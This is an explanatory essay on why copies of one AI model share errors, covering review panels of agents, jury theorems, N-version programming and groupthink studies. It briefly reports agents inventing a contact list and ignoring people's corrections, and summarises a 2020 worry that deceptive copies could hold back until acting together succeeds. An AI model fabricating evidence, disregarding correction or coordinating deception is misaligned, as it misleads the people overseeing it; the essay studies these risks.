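# Groupthink and shared blind spots among copies of one AI model

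## What copies of one model share, and two ways they can fail together

Many copies of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, can run at once. Companies build teams of AI agents this way. An agent is a program in which a model plans, acts through software tools and responds to the results. In the simplest team, every member runs the same model. One writes, others review, and another approves the result. The members are worse at catching one another's mistakes when they tend to make the same ones.

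Suppose a company wants its chat program to save money by deleting the model's old working notes once, when a conversation has been idle for more than an hour. A copy of the model writes code that deletes the notes after the idle hour but then keeps deleting them on every later turn. Three more copies review the code. Each sees that it checks for the idle hour and deletes the notes, and approves it. All four copies have missed the same fault, but a manager who sees three approvals will probably count them as three reasons for confidence.

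The four copies are invented, but the fault is real. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shipped it in its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, and for about two weeks the tool seemed forgetful and repetitive to some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. When the company later reran its automated reviewer on the change with the related code to read, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic does not report which model, if any, wrote the code, so the case does not prove that the author and reviewer shared a weakness. The human reviewers also missed the bug.

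### Weights, sampling and context

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers that determine these scores, often billions of them, are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights, first on a vast body of text and then on examples and feedback that shape how the model answers. The developer then stops changing the weights and saves them in a file. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that for Claude, every server running a given model loads the same file, which never changes (quoted in Willison, 2024).

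A copy, then, is one running instance of a model. It has the same weights as every other instance, but its own prompt, its own conversation and its own random sampling. The sampling comes in when the program picks a token. If the candidates have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the program picks candidate i with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Take a reviewer about to write either "approve", with a score of 2, or "reject", with a score of 0. At T = 1 it writes "approve" 88% of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 98%, and at T = 2 it falls to 73%. Temperature changes how often the less likely word comes up, but "approve" stays the favourite at every setting. Since each token feeds into the next prediction, one early difference can still lead two copies with the same prompt to quite different texts.

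The larger differences between copies come from their contexts. Copies can have different roles, such as author and critic, and different tools, so that one can run code while another can only read. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out that copies have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only for a single subtask, without knowing where it fits. What is already in a conversation can strongly affect a model's answers. The experiments in *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers in a model's conversation before asking for another answer. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of wrong answers grew, even on problems the model could reliably solve at the first attempt, and more than three quarters of its wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. A reviewing copy that starts a new conversation avoids this particular problem.

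Copies of one model share whatever is in its weights. They learned from the same training data, with the same gaps, and they have the same values and habits, such as which parts of a program they check twice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and priorities that Anthropic tries to train into its general-access models. It also describes how a Claude should direct other copies: it acts as their client when it hands out subtasks, and treats what they send back as information rather than as orders. These roles change which copy instructs which, but not the copies' trained values.

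Models from different companies differ in their values. In a 2025 test, Anthropic asked models whether an internet provider should charge low-income communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. A committee of Claude copies and a committee of GPT copies would probably have voted opposite ways on this question, each by a comfortable majority.

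Random sampling therefore corrects some mistakes much better than others. If a model overlooks a certain fault in 3 readings out of 10, three reviewing copies, each sampling afresh from the same prompt, will all overlook it less than 3% of the time (0.3³). If the model overlooks a fault in 98 readings out of 100, all three copies will overlook it 94% of the time. The second fault lies in a blind spot, a kind of case that the model gets wrong almost every time.

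Measurements suggest that blind spots make up much of what models get wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested a set of small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from one model correlated at 0.91, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.59. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined models that approve or reject cases. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with an estimated correlation close to 1. Different models also had errors in common, though fewer. Neither study could show that models of the same family have more similar errors than unrelated models do. This is consistent with the extra similarity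 being specific to one set of weights, though both studies may have missed a small effect of family membership.

### Shared error and conformity

Several copies or models working on one task form a collective, whether or not they communicate. In a shared error, each member works on the case alone and makes the same mistake, so the collective can reach a unanimous wrong answer without any communication. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a bank's fraud detection system. Five agents, all variants of one base model, monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risks, check compliance and raise alerts. Fraudsters find a wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. No agent raises an alarm, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree.

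Members can also fail together through communication. They see one another's answers, and some give up a right answer for a wrong one that the group seems to support. Conformity means changing an answer because others gave a different one, whether or not they gave reasons. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a panel of agents plans a product launch. An early speaker pushes for aggressive social-media advertising, the others agree, and the panel drops trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the market better. A likely cause is that developers train models to be agreeable to users. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that among agents this disposition pulls each member towards the apparent consensus, and that the pull grows with every member who joins.

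The final vote doesn't distinguish shared error from conformity. Either looks like corroboration to an overseer, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns about agents built on one model. Telling them apart requires recording each member's answer before it sees the others'. Discussion caused the error if those first answers were right and then changed, but not if they were already wrong.

The difference matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against the other. To reduce conformity, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers during the first response, varying the order in which agents contribute, shortening the record of past exchanges and adding a member whose job is to dissent. Hiding answers would not have helped the four copies in the chat-program example, because each could go wrong without seeing another's verdict. They needed either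 a reviewer that makes different mistakes, which usually means a different model, or a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgment. A script that leaves a conversation idle for an hour, resumes it and counts the deletions over the next few turns would expose the fault, whichever model wrote the code.

Groups made up of different models can also talk themselves into a false belief. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together in a shared digital environment. Reid and colleagues recount that in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude model that went to look for the list created an empty file with a fitting name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people told them repeatedly that there was no list. Because the agents ran different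 models, shared weights cannot fully explain the episode. Reid and colleagues class it as a drift in shared understanding rather than as false consensus, because the belief spread from agent to agent through a file and no vote took place.

Only conformity resembles groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions that groups make because their members strive for agreement. Copies that don't know each other's answers can't be striving for agreement. When they all fail together, they are more like one person proofreading the same page four times and missing the same mistake.

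Real teams often mix the two. If three of four copies share an error and the fourth happens to sample the right answer, discussion may persuade the fourth to join the majority. A reviewer can also adopt a mistake from the material under review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude and GPT models as code reviewers, and in one task, from the Selenium software project, all of them endorsed the same faulty condition. The code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do, and the reviewers took that as evidence that it did so. These claims were enough to make the reviewers agree, even though they had no discussion and did not all share the same weights.

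### Where the worry came from

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an early statement of the concern in a 2020 post. The post discussed whether AI "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes advanced enough to transform the world, would be homogeneous. Hubinger's reasoning was mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organisations will buy access to the system or imitate how it was trained. Hubinger concluded that the world's AI systems would then be about equally aligned with what people intend, or about equally misaligned. If they were deceptive, they could all hold back until acting together would succeed, and people might not get the warning that a single system misbehaving early would provide.

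A critic replied that calling systems "homogeneous" requires saying what they have in common. Systems may run on the same algorithms but be adapted to particular tasks with different data, and alignment might depend heavily on that data. The critic added that humans are also built much alike and still fail to coordinate. The objection about data is weaker for exact copies, because their weights are identical, including any changes from that adaptation. Exact copies can still fail to coordinate, though, since two copies that serve different clients can have opposed goals.

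Hubinger's worry was about motives, while the later risk reports deal mainly with ordinary unreliability, so their claims are easier to test. In 2025 Reid and colleagues listed "monoculture collapse" and "conformity bias" as separate failures. They observed that teams of agents are normally built on one base model, because using several costs more and is less convenient. Gradient Institute, which produced the report, has since written that monoculture collapse among agents was largely a theoretical concern at the time. Its 2026 report for the Australian government treats monoculture collapse as a structural pathway, and conformity bias as a dynamic one, to the same outcome, "false consensus".

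In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives scale as one reason for caution about acting alone, since a model's errors can multiply across conversations. Anthropic also writes there that people who tried to seize power illegitimately used to need many helpers, any of whom could refuse, and asks Claude to think of itself as one or more of those "many hands". The need for helpers protected people partly because the helpers differed, but copies with the same trained values may well all refuse or all comply.

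### The case for relying on copies

Using many copies also has advantages. A developer can start a thousand copies in the time it takes to find one human reviewer. The copies do not tire, and they have no careers or reputations to defend against each other, though a company can create rivalry by giving them conflicting targets. Askell and colleagues hope that many copies working together might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. In software, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can take over code review from humans. Its main proposal for reducing missed defects is to have several agents review each change independently, perhaps with different models and prompts, and to accept the change only if they all agree. The paper concedes that a model family that both writes and reviews code may have the same blind spots in both jobs.

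Repeated attempts also help in practice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of twenty programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. On average, a single attempt completed a chain 51% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts by the same model did so 71% of the time. The gain is far smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, since eight independent attempts with a 51% chance each would all fail on fewer than 1 chain in 200. Some chains were hard for every model, and on 16% all ten failed at the first attempt. Benefiting from repeated attempts also requires identifying the successful ones. The study used hidden tests to do this; models that had to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time.

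Voting can replace a judge, and it can help even when errors are far from independent. In N-version programming, an old technique for safety-critical software, separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 versions of a missile-interception program from different combinations of agent, model and programming language, and ran them all on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of all possible trios never failed. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the versions shared. The versions came from a range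 of models, so trios drawn from a single model might gain less.

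## Theory: how much agreement is worth when judges share errors

Voting helped the missile-interception programs even though their failures overlapped. In general, how much it helps depends on how the errors overlap and on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. Political theorists and software engineers worked out most of the mathematics decades before anyone used panels of language models. They started from a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

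### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so learning that one judge erred doesn't change the odds for the others. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) divides Condorcet's theorem into two claims. The first is that a committee's majority is more reliable than any single member, and more so in a larger committee. The second is that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the committee grows without limit. Both assume that members err independently and that each does better than chance.

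When the judges do worse than chance, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right, because voting amplifies whatever answer a typical judge favours. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 35.2%, and a majority of nine with probability 26.7%.

A model that is accurate on average can still do worse than chance on particular questions. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth. The table compares the accuracy of majority votes among copies of this model with the accuracy Condorcet's theorem would give if the model were right 80% of the time on every question.

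| Copies voting | Majority right, same risk on every question | Majority right, one fifth of questions hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.4% |

When a fifth of the questions are hard, five copies do best. Adding more barely improves accuracy on the easier questions, and each further pair makes the group more likely to get the hard ones wrong. A very large group is right on exactly the questions that a single copy gets right more than half the time. Here that is 80% of them, so a hundred copies are hardly better than one.

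In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List attribute the failure of independence to the evidence jurors share. Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent given the truth would hold if the truth were the last influence common to all the votes. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, which comes between the truth and their votes. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. Copies of one model often share the evidence in the prompt, and they also share the weights they use to interpret it.

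Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, that judges err independently and that each is better than chance, are in fundamental tension. For example, copies of one model that sample separately from the same prompt err independently on any one question, but they may be worse than chance on that question. Averaged over many questions, the copies are better than chance, but their errors are no longer independent because they fall mostly on the same hard questions.

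Pivato proves that voters with correlated errors can still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between their errors (how far the errors rise and fall together) shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A society can meet this condition if its social network is not too densely connected. A group of copies of one model cannot, because the covariance between any two copies stays the same however many are added.

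### Why all the copies fail at once

Let p be the chance that one copy gets a particular question wrong, and let E[ ] be the average over all questions. A single copy's overall error rate is then E[p]. If n copies sample separately, they all get that question wrong with probability pⁿ, so their overall rate of failing together is E[pⁿ].

Anyone who assumed independence would calculate (E[p])ⁿ instead, which is too low unless every question carries the same risk. With two copies the gap is easy to find. The variance of p, which measures how much the risk differs between questions, is by definition E[p²] − (E[p])². Rearranging gives

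E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p),

and a variance is never negative. For larger n the same conclusion follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve pⁿ bends upwards, so averaging pⁿ over several values of p gives at least as much as raising the average p to the power n.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions. If the risk is 10% on every question and copies err independently, three copies all fail on 0.1³, or 0.1%, of them. Now suppose that 8% of the questions are blind spots, which every copy gets wrong, and that the remaining two percentage points of error are spread evenly over the other 92%. Each copy then errs on about 2.2% of those other questions, and three copies almost never all miss the same one. But all three fail on every blind spot, so the joint failure rate is about 8%, eighty times the rate if errors were independent.

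Unanimity is therefore weak evidence when copies share blind spots. The figures here assume that wrong copies all give the same wrong answer. With equal risk on every question, three copies are unanimously right 72.9% of the time and unanimously wrong 0.1% of the time, so a unanimous answer has only a 0.14% chance of being wrong. With the blind spots, they are unanimously right on about 86.1% of questions and unanimously wrong on about 8.0%. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is 8.0 / (86.1 + 8.0), or about 8.5%, barely below the 10% risk of relying on a single copy.

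Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this argument for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In place of p, they used the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. They proved that randomly drawn programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input, even if the teams never communicate. Drawing programmers at random from a population was partly a thought experiment, but it describes copies of a language model almost literally, since each new copy given the same prompt draws its answer at random from the same distribution.

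Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how p varies in practice, so they tried invented distributions. In one, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and at most a tenth of the programmers get any given input wrong. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes five versions if failures are independent, but seventeen under their model. In another distribution, there are inputs that more than half the programmers get wrong, and no number of versions gets the failure rate below 5 in a million. In a third, the system is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse as more are added, much as it did after five copies in the table above. They also show that if at most half the programmers get any given input wrong, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

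### Two formulas for the effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is a convenient summary of all this. It is the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel. Two formulas for it are in use, and they can give quite different answers.

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula comes from survey sampling, where people from one neighbourhood tend to answer alike. Suppose k judges each make errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

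effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, the number of independent judges the panel is worth approaches a ceiling of 1/r. For the small models that made numerical estimates, two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so any number of copies is worth at most 1.1 independent judges. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which puts the ceiling at 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to right-or-wrong verdicts, taking r as the average correlation over all pairs of judges.

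Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, count joint failures instead. Independent judges who each err with probability q would all err with probability qⁿ, so n is the logarithm of the joint failure rate divided by the logarithm of the individual one:

effective number = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

If each copy is wrong with probability p on a given question, the result lies between 1 and the number of copies. It equals the number of copies if p is the same on every question, and 1 if each copy is either always right or always wrong on any given question. In the example with blind spots, the result is ln 0.08 / ln 0.1, or 1.1, and Kish's formula gives 1.17 for the same three copies.

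The formulas can give different results for larger groups. Model A is the one in the example, with blind spots on 8% of questions and scattered errors elsewhere. Model B errs 80% of the time on 12.5% of questions and never on the rest. Both are wrong 10% of the time overall, with a correlation of 0.78 between the errors of two copies, so Kish's formula gives both the same number of effective judges. But ten copies of A are all wrong on 8% of questions, while ten copies of B are all wrong on only 1.3%, because at least one of the ten usually samples the right answer. The joint-failure formula therefore gives 1.1 effective judges for A and 1.9 for B.

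A company that holds back a change when any one reviewer objects should therefore prefer copies of B, while one that takes a majority vote should prefer A. With enough copies, a majority of B's gets the whole 12.5% wrong, which is worse than one copy alone, while a majority of A's gets only the 8% wrong. No single correlation can capture both facts, which is why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could describe how programs fail together. Kish's formula suits judges whose answers are averaged, and the joint-failure formula suits checks in which one dissenting judge is enough.

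The joint-failure formula also implies that a model can become more accurate with almost no change in how often its copies all fail together. Suppose the developer of A trains away all its scattered errors but none of its blind spots. One copy now errs on 8% of questions instead of 10%, but three copies still all fail on 8%, and the effective number of judges falls from 1.1 to exactly 1. Beaumaster and Schrater use this mechanism to explain why, in their tests, accuracy improved much faster from model to model than joint failure did.

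### When shared errors help

So far we have considered copies that judge the same thing, where any overlap in their errors makes the extra checks less useful. Copies also divide work among themselves, and in that case overlapping errors can help.

Suppose two copies of a model each translate half of every contract, and each makes a serious mistake in 20% of contracts. The client can use a translation only if both halves are sound. If the mistakes are independent, then out of 100 contracts, 32 have a mistake in one half and 4 have mistakes in both, so 36 are unusable. If the copies always make mistakes on the same contracts, only 20 are unusable. Shared errors do less damage here because the second mistake always falls on a contract that the first has already made unusable.

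Suppose the two copies review a finished translation, and either can stop a mistake from going out. If each misses 20% of mistakes independently, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. Each copy's accuracy and the degree of overlap are the same as in the contract example, but here the overlap lets through five times as many mistakes.

Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version for errors that are positively associated, which is a strong form of tending to occur together. If each extra error does less damage when others have already occurred, shared errors do no harm on average and usually help. The clearest case is a chain that breaks if any link fails. If each extra error does more damage, shared errors do no good on average and usually hurt, most clearly in a set of backups that fails only when every backup does.

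Majority voting fits neither condition. With three voters, one error doesn't change the result, a second makes the group wrong, and a third makes no further difference. Whether shared errors help depends on how accurate the voters are. If each voter errs 20% of the time, complete overlap in their errors raises the group's failure rate from 10.4% to 20%. If each errs 60% of the time, complete overlap lowers it from 64.8% to 60%, because a majority of independent voters would be wrong more often than a single voter.

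Many real tasks contain both chains and backups. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted a net gain from shared errors in one version of the card game Hanabi, but the two effects cancelled out. They also prove that when errors interact and can do harm, no rule based on individual accuracy can give the right answer for every system, because two systems with equally accurate members can differ so much in how their errors coincide that one helps and the other does harm.

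### Programs that fail together

In the early 1980s, it was an open question whether separately written programs share errors. Engineers were already running pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling, and advocates of N-version programming assumed that two programs would rarely contain the same fault.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification for deciding when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those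 of a program they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

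About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a line. Neither mistake came from an ambiguous specification. The common faults did not arise from one university's teaching either, since in the preliminary analysis each involved programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the common mistakes.

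Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, but some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse critics of misdescribing the experiment.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that, in the same data, systems taking a majority vote among three of the programs were still ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. Some trios, however, were considerably worse than some single programs. The main obstacle to using this method was that three versions take roughly three times the work. Language models have made programs much easier to write, and according to *Reliability via N-version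 programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

Littlewood and colleagues note that running identical copies of an ordinary program gives no protection against design mistakes, because the copies all fail on the same inputs. Copies of a language model fall somewhere between identical programs and programs written by different people, because random sampling makes their outputs vary somewhat.

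Small differences in input or internal state can keep copies of a program from failing together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many failures depended on a momentary state that the two machines did not share. In a separate experiment, researchers reran a faulty program with a slightly altered input after it failed. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Giving copies of a language model different prompts may likewise prevent some errors but not others.

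A bigger change is to use different methods of development, or different models. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that models A and B get a given question wrong. One copy of each will both fail at a rate of

E[p_A] × E[p_B] + Cov(p_A, p_B).

For two different models, the covariance replaces the variance used in the formula for two copies of one model. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose half the questions are algebra and half are geometry. Model A has a 20% chance of erring on each algebra question and never errs on geometry, and model B does the reverse. Two copies of A both fail on 2% of all questions, independent judges with the same overall accuracy would both fail on 1%, and A and B never both fail. Littlewood and colleagues think that negative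 covariance is possible but that nobody could safely assume it in practice. The covariance was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs from the two universities.

The formula also separates two sources of correlated error. Both p_A and p_B rise on questions that are hard for every model, and their covariance measures this shared difficulty. If A and B are equally accurate and equally variable, the variance of p_A minus this covariance measures model-specific error, which copies of A share with each other but not with B. Replacing a copy of A with B removes the model-specific error but leaves the shared difficulty.

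When the models are not equally good, a mixed team can do worse than copies of the best model. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that the members of a mixed team all fail together at most as often as the geometric mean of the rates for teams of copies of each member. If two copies of A fail together on 1% of questions and two copies of B on 16%, the bound for one of each is 4%. That is far below the rate for two copies of B, but the mixed pair could still do worse than two copies of A. For systems in which one correct member is enough, Littlewood and Miller showed that it is best to divide a fixed number of places evenly among equally good methods. This does not always hold for majority voting among three programs. In some constructed cases, programs made by three different methods do worse than three made by one method.

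### Does diversity beat ability?

A more famous argument for mixing goes further, holding that variety can matter more than skill. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their problem-solvers search for the best of many possible solutions. Each starts with one solution, improves it as far as its method allows and stops. *The Logic of Diversity* explains the idea with solvers that take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. A team of the best individual solvers gains little from taking turns, because they tend to resemble each other and get stuck in the same places.

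In Hong and Page's simulation, solvers searched 2,000 positions arranged in a circle, each with a random value. Each solver was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, so there were 6,840 possible solvers. Ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group than the ten with the best individual performance.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that one solver is best on average. A solver also gains nothing from working on its own result again, so a hundred copies of it do no better than one. Under these conditions, a large enough team of randomly chosen solvers beats an equally large team of the best performers from a much larger random pool.

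In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks both parts of the paper, beginning with a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem fails if two solutions can be equally good, because a solver may move from one to the other without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs it, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. If six solvers are each assigned a face of a die, fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and together they always find the best solution. In ten thousand throws the best solver turns up more than fifty times, so the fifty "best performers" are all copies of it and get stuck wherever it does. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every solver with many copies of one solver. Thompson objects that nobody hires that way, because job applicants cannot be cloned.

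Developers can and do run many copies of one language model. Thompson says of algorithms in general that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. The theorem's strangest assumption, that identical solvers all get stuck in the same place, is therefore its most realistic one for a team of identical AI agents. It isn't quite true, because sampling can let a second copy succeed where the first got stuck, as repeated attempts sometimes did on Cuadron and Gupta's chains of programming requests. It does hold in a blind spot, where every copy fails. The theorem's other assumption, that some solver can always move on, looks doubtful for today's models, since all ten agents failed on some of those chains at the first attempt.

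Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but explains it differently. The random team may have won because random choices often improve algorithms. When Thompson picked teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. The result also depends on the landscape. When values are purely random, a solver that does well on one landscape has shown little skill that would carry over to another. On smoother landscapes, where neighbouring solutions have similar values, teams of the best performers win, although a larger pool of methods can restore the advantage of diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when.

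Page's argument for diversity does not rest on that theorem alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page extends the case to prediction, and there a result that carries the name "diversity prediction theorem" is beyond dispute, because it is a piece of algebra. When a group averages its numerical predictions,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their predictions.

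The variance measures the group's diversity. Copies that predict nearly the same number have almost no variance, so their average is about as wrong as each of them. Diverse groups are not always accurate, since a new member can increase the members' average error as well as the variance.

Suppose the true value is 100 and two copies of a model both predict 120, so their average is off by 20. Now suppose a weaker model, off by 30, replaces one of the copies. If the weaker model predicts 70, the average becomes 95, which is off by 5. If it predicts 130, the average becomes 125, which is off by 25. The weaker model is equally inaccurate in both cases, but it improves the average only when its error is in the opposite direction from the remaining copy's.

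## Studies of human groups: groupthink, diversity and dissent

The formulas so far take each judge's answer as given. People who meet to make a decision hear one another's views before deciding, and most care how the others see them. Psychologists have studied for decades how this changes decisions, often under the name "groupthink", which the writer William H. Whyte coined in 1952 and Irving Janis made famous twenty years later.

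### Janis's theory

Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to explain how able and experienced advisers could agree on plans that soon looked absurd. The best-known case is the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy allowed about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and try to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The plan was for the exiles to escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but the mountains were about eighty miles away across swamp and jungle, and apparently none of Kennedy's advisers had checked a map. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of those advisers, wrote to Kennedy opposing the invasion but said little in the meetings. In Janis's account, the president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and now needed everyone's help.

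In his 1972 book, Janis defined groupthink as occurring in a cohesive group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller, 1993, *Beyond Fiasco*).

The theory is a causal chain that starts with cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Four organisational faults make groupthink more likely: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred plan, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and outlooks. Stress also makes it more likely. Members may face an outside threat and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's. Recent failures, a very hard task or the lack of any morally acceptable option may also have shaken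 their confidence.

These conditions make members strive for agreement, which has eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, as Schlesinger did, so everyone thinks the group is unanimous. They pressure anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group, as Robert Kennedy did.

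The decision then suffers from up to seven defects. The group considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't re-examine the risks of the plan it prefers or the merits of the ones it rejected. It gathers too little information, favours evidence that supports its plan, and makes no backup plan.

Janis's main contrasting case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy had many of the same advisers as during the Bay of Pigs but had since changed how the group worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that the others would speak freely, split the group into smaller ones, invited outside experts and asked Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen to challenge every proposal. The group at first favoured an air strike but eventually recommended a naval blockade. Janis based much of his advice on this case, including that leaders hold back their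 own views at first and that a group meet again after reaching a preliminary agreement so that members can voice remaining doubts.

### How the theory fared when others tested it

Janis worked from histories and memoirs. Aldag notes in *The Psychologist* that Janis did not write about experiments and apparently considered them sterile and artificial. Other researchers re-examined his cases and ran experiments, and Esser (1998) reviewed both kinds of evidence in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

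Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the most thorough study of cases in 1992. They examined the seven decisions that Janis had analysed and three more that he had suggested as candidates. For each decision, they used a technique called a Q-sort, in which coders ranked a fixed set of statements by how well they described the group as portrayed in a particular history. Tetlock and colleagues then compared the rankings with what a perfect example of groupthink would produce. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. Of the three candidates, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted the pattern, but two American rescue operations, for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and for the hostages in Iran, did not.

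Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Faults in organisation and procedure strongly predicted striving for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted the defects. Cohesion and the stressful situation predicted very little. This was a problem for the theory, because Janis had considered cohesion the most important condition.

In 1989, Clark McCauley found that every group in Janis's set of cases was cohesive, including the ones that decided well, so cohesion could not explain why some decided badly. McCauley split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions, a hasty one to respond with force and a careful one about what kind of force, and counted the first as groupthink. That made six groupthink decisions and two good ones. Six of the conditions McCauley examined varied between the cases. Counting each condition once per decision, Aldag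 and Fuller reported that these six were present in 21 of 36 possible instances for the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 for the good ones. Without the Watergate cover-up, which had all six, the groupthink figure falls to 15 of 30.

McCauley also asked whether the members had been persuaded. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some members went along in public while disagreeing in private. In the other four groupthink decisions, members seem to have believed in what they were doing.

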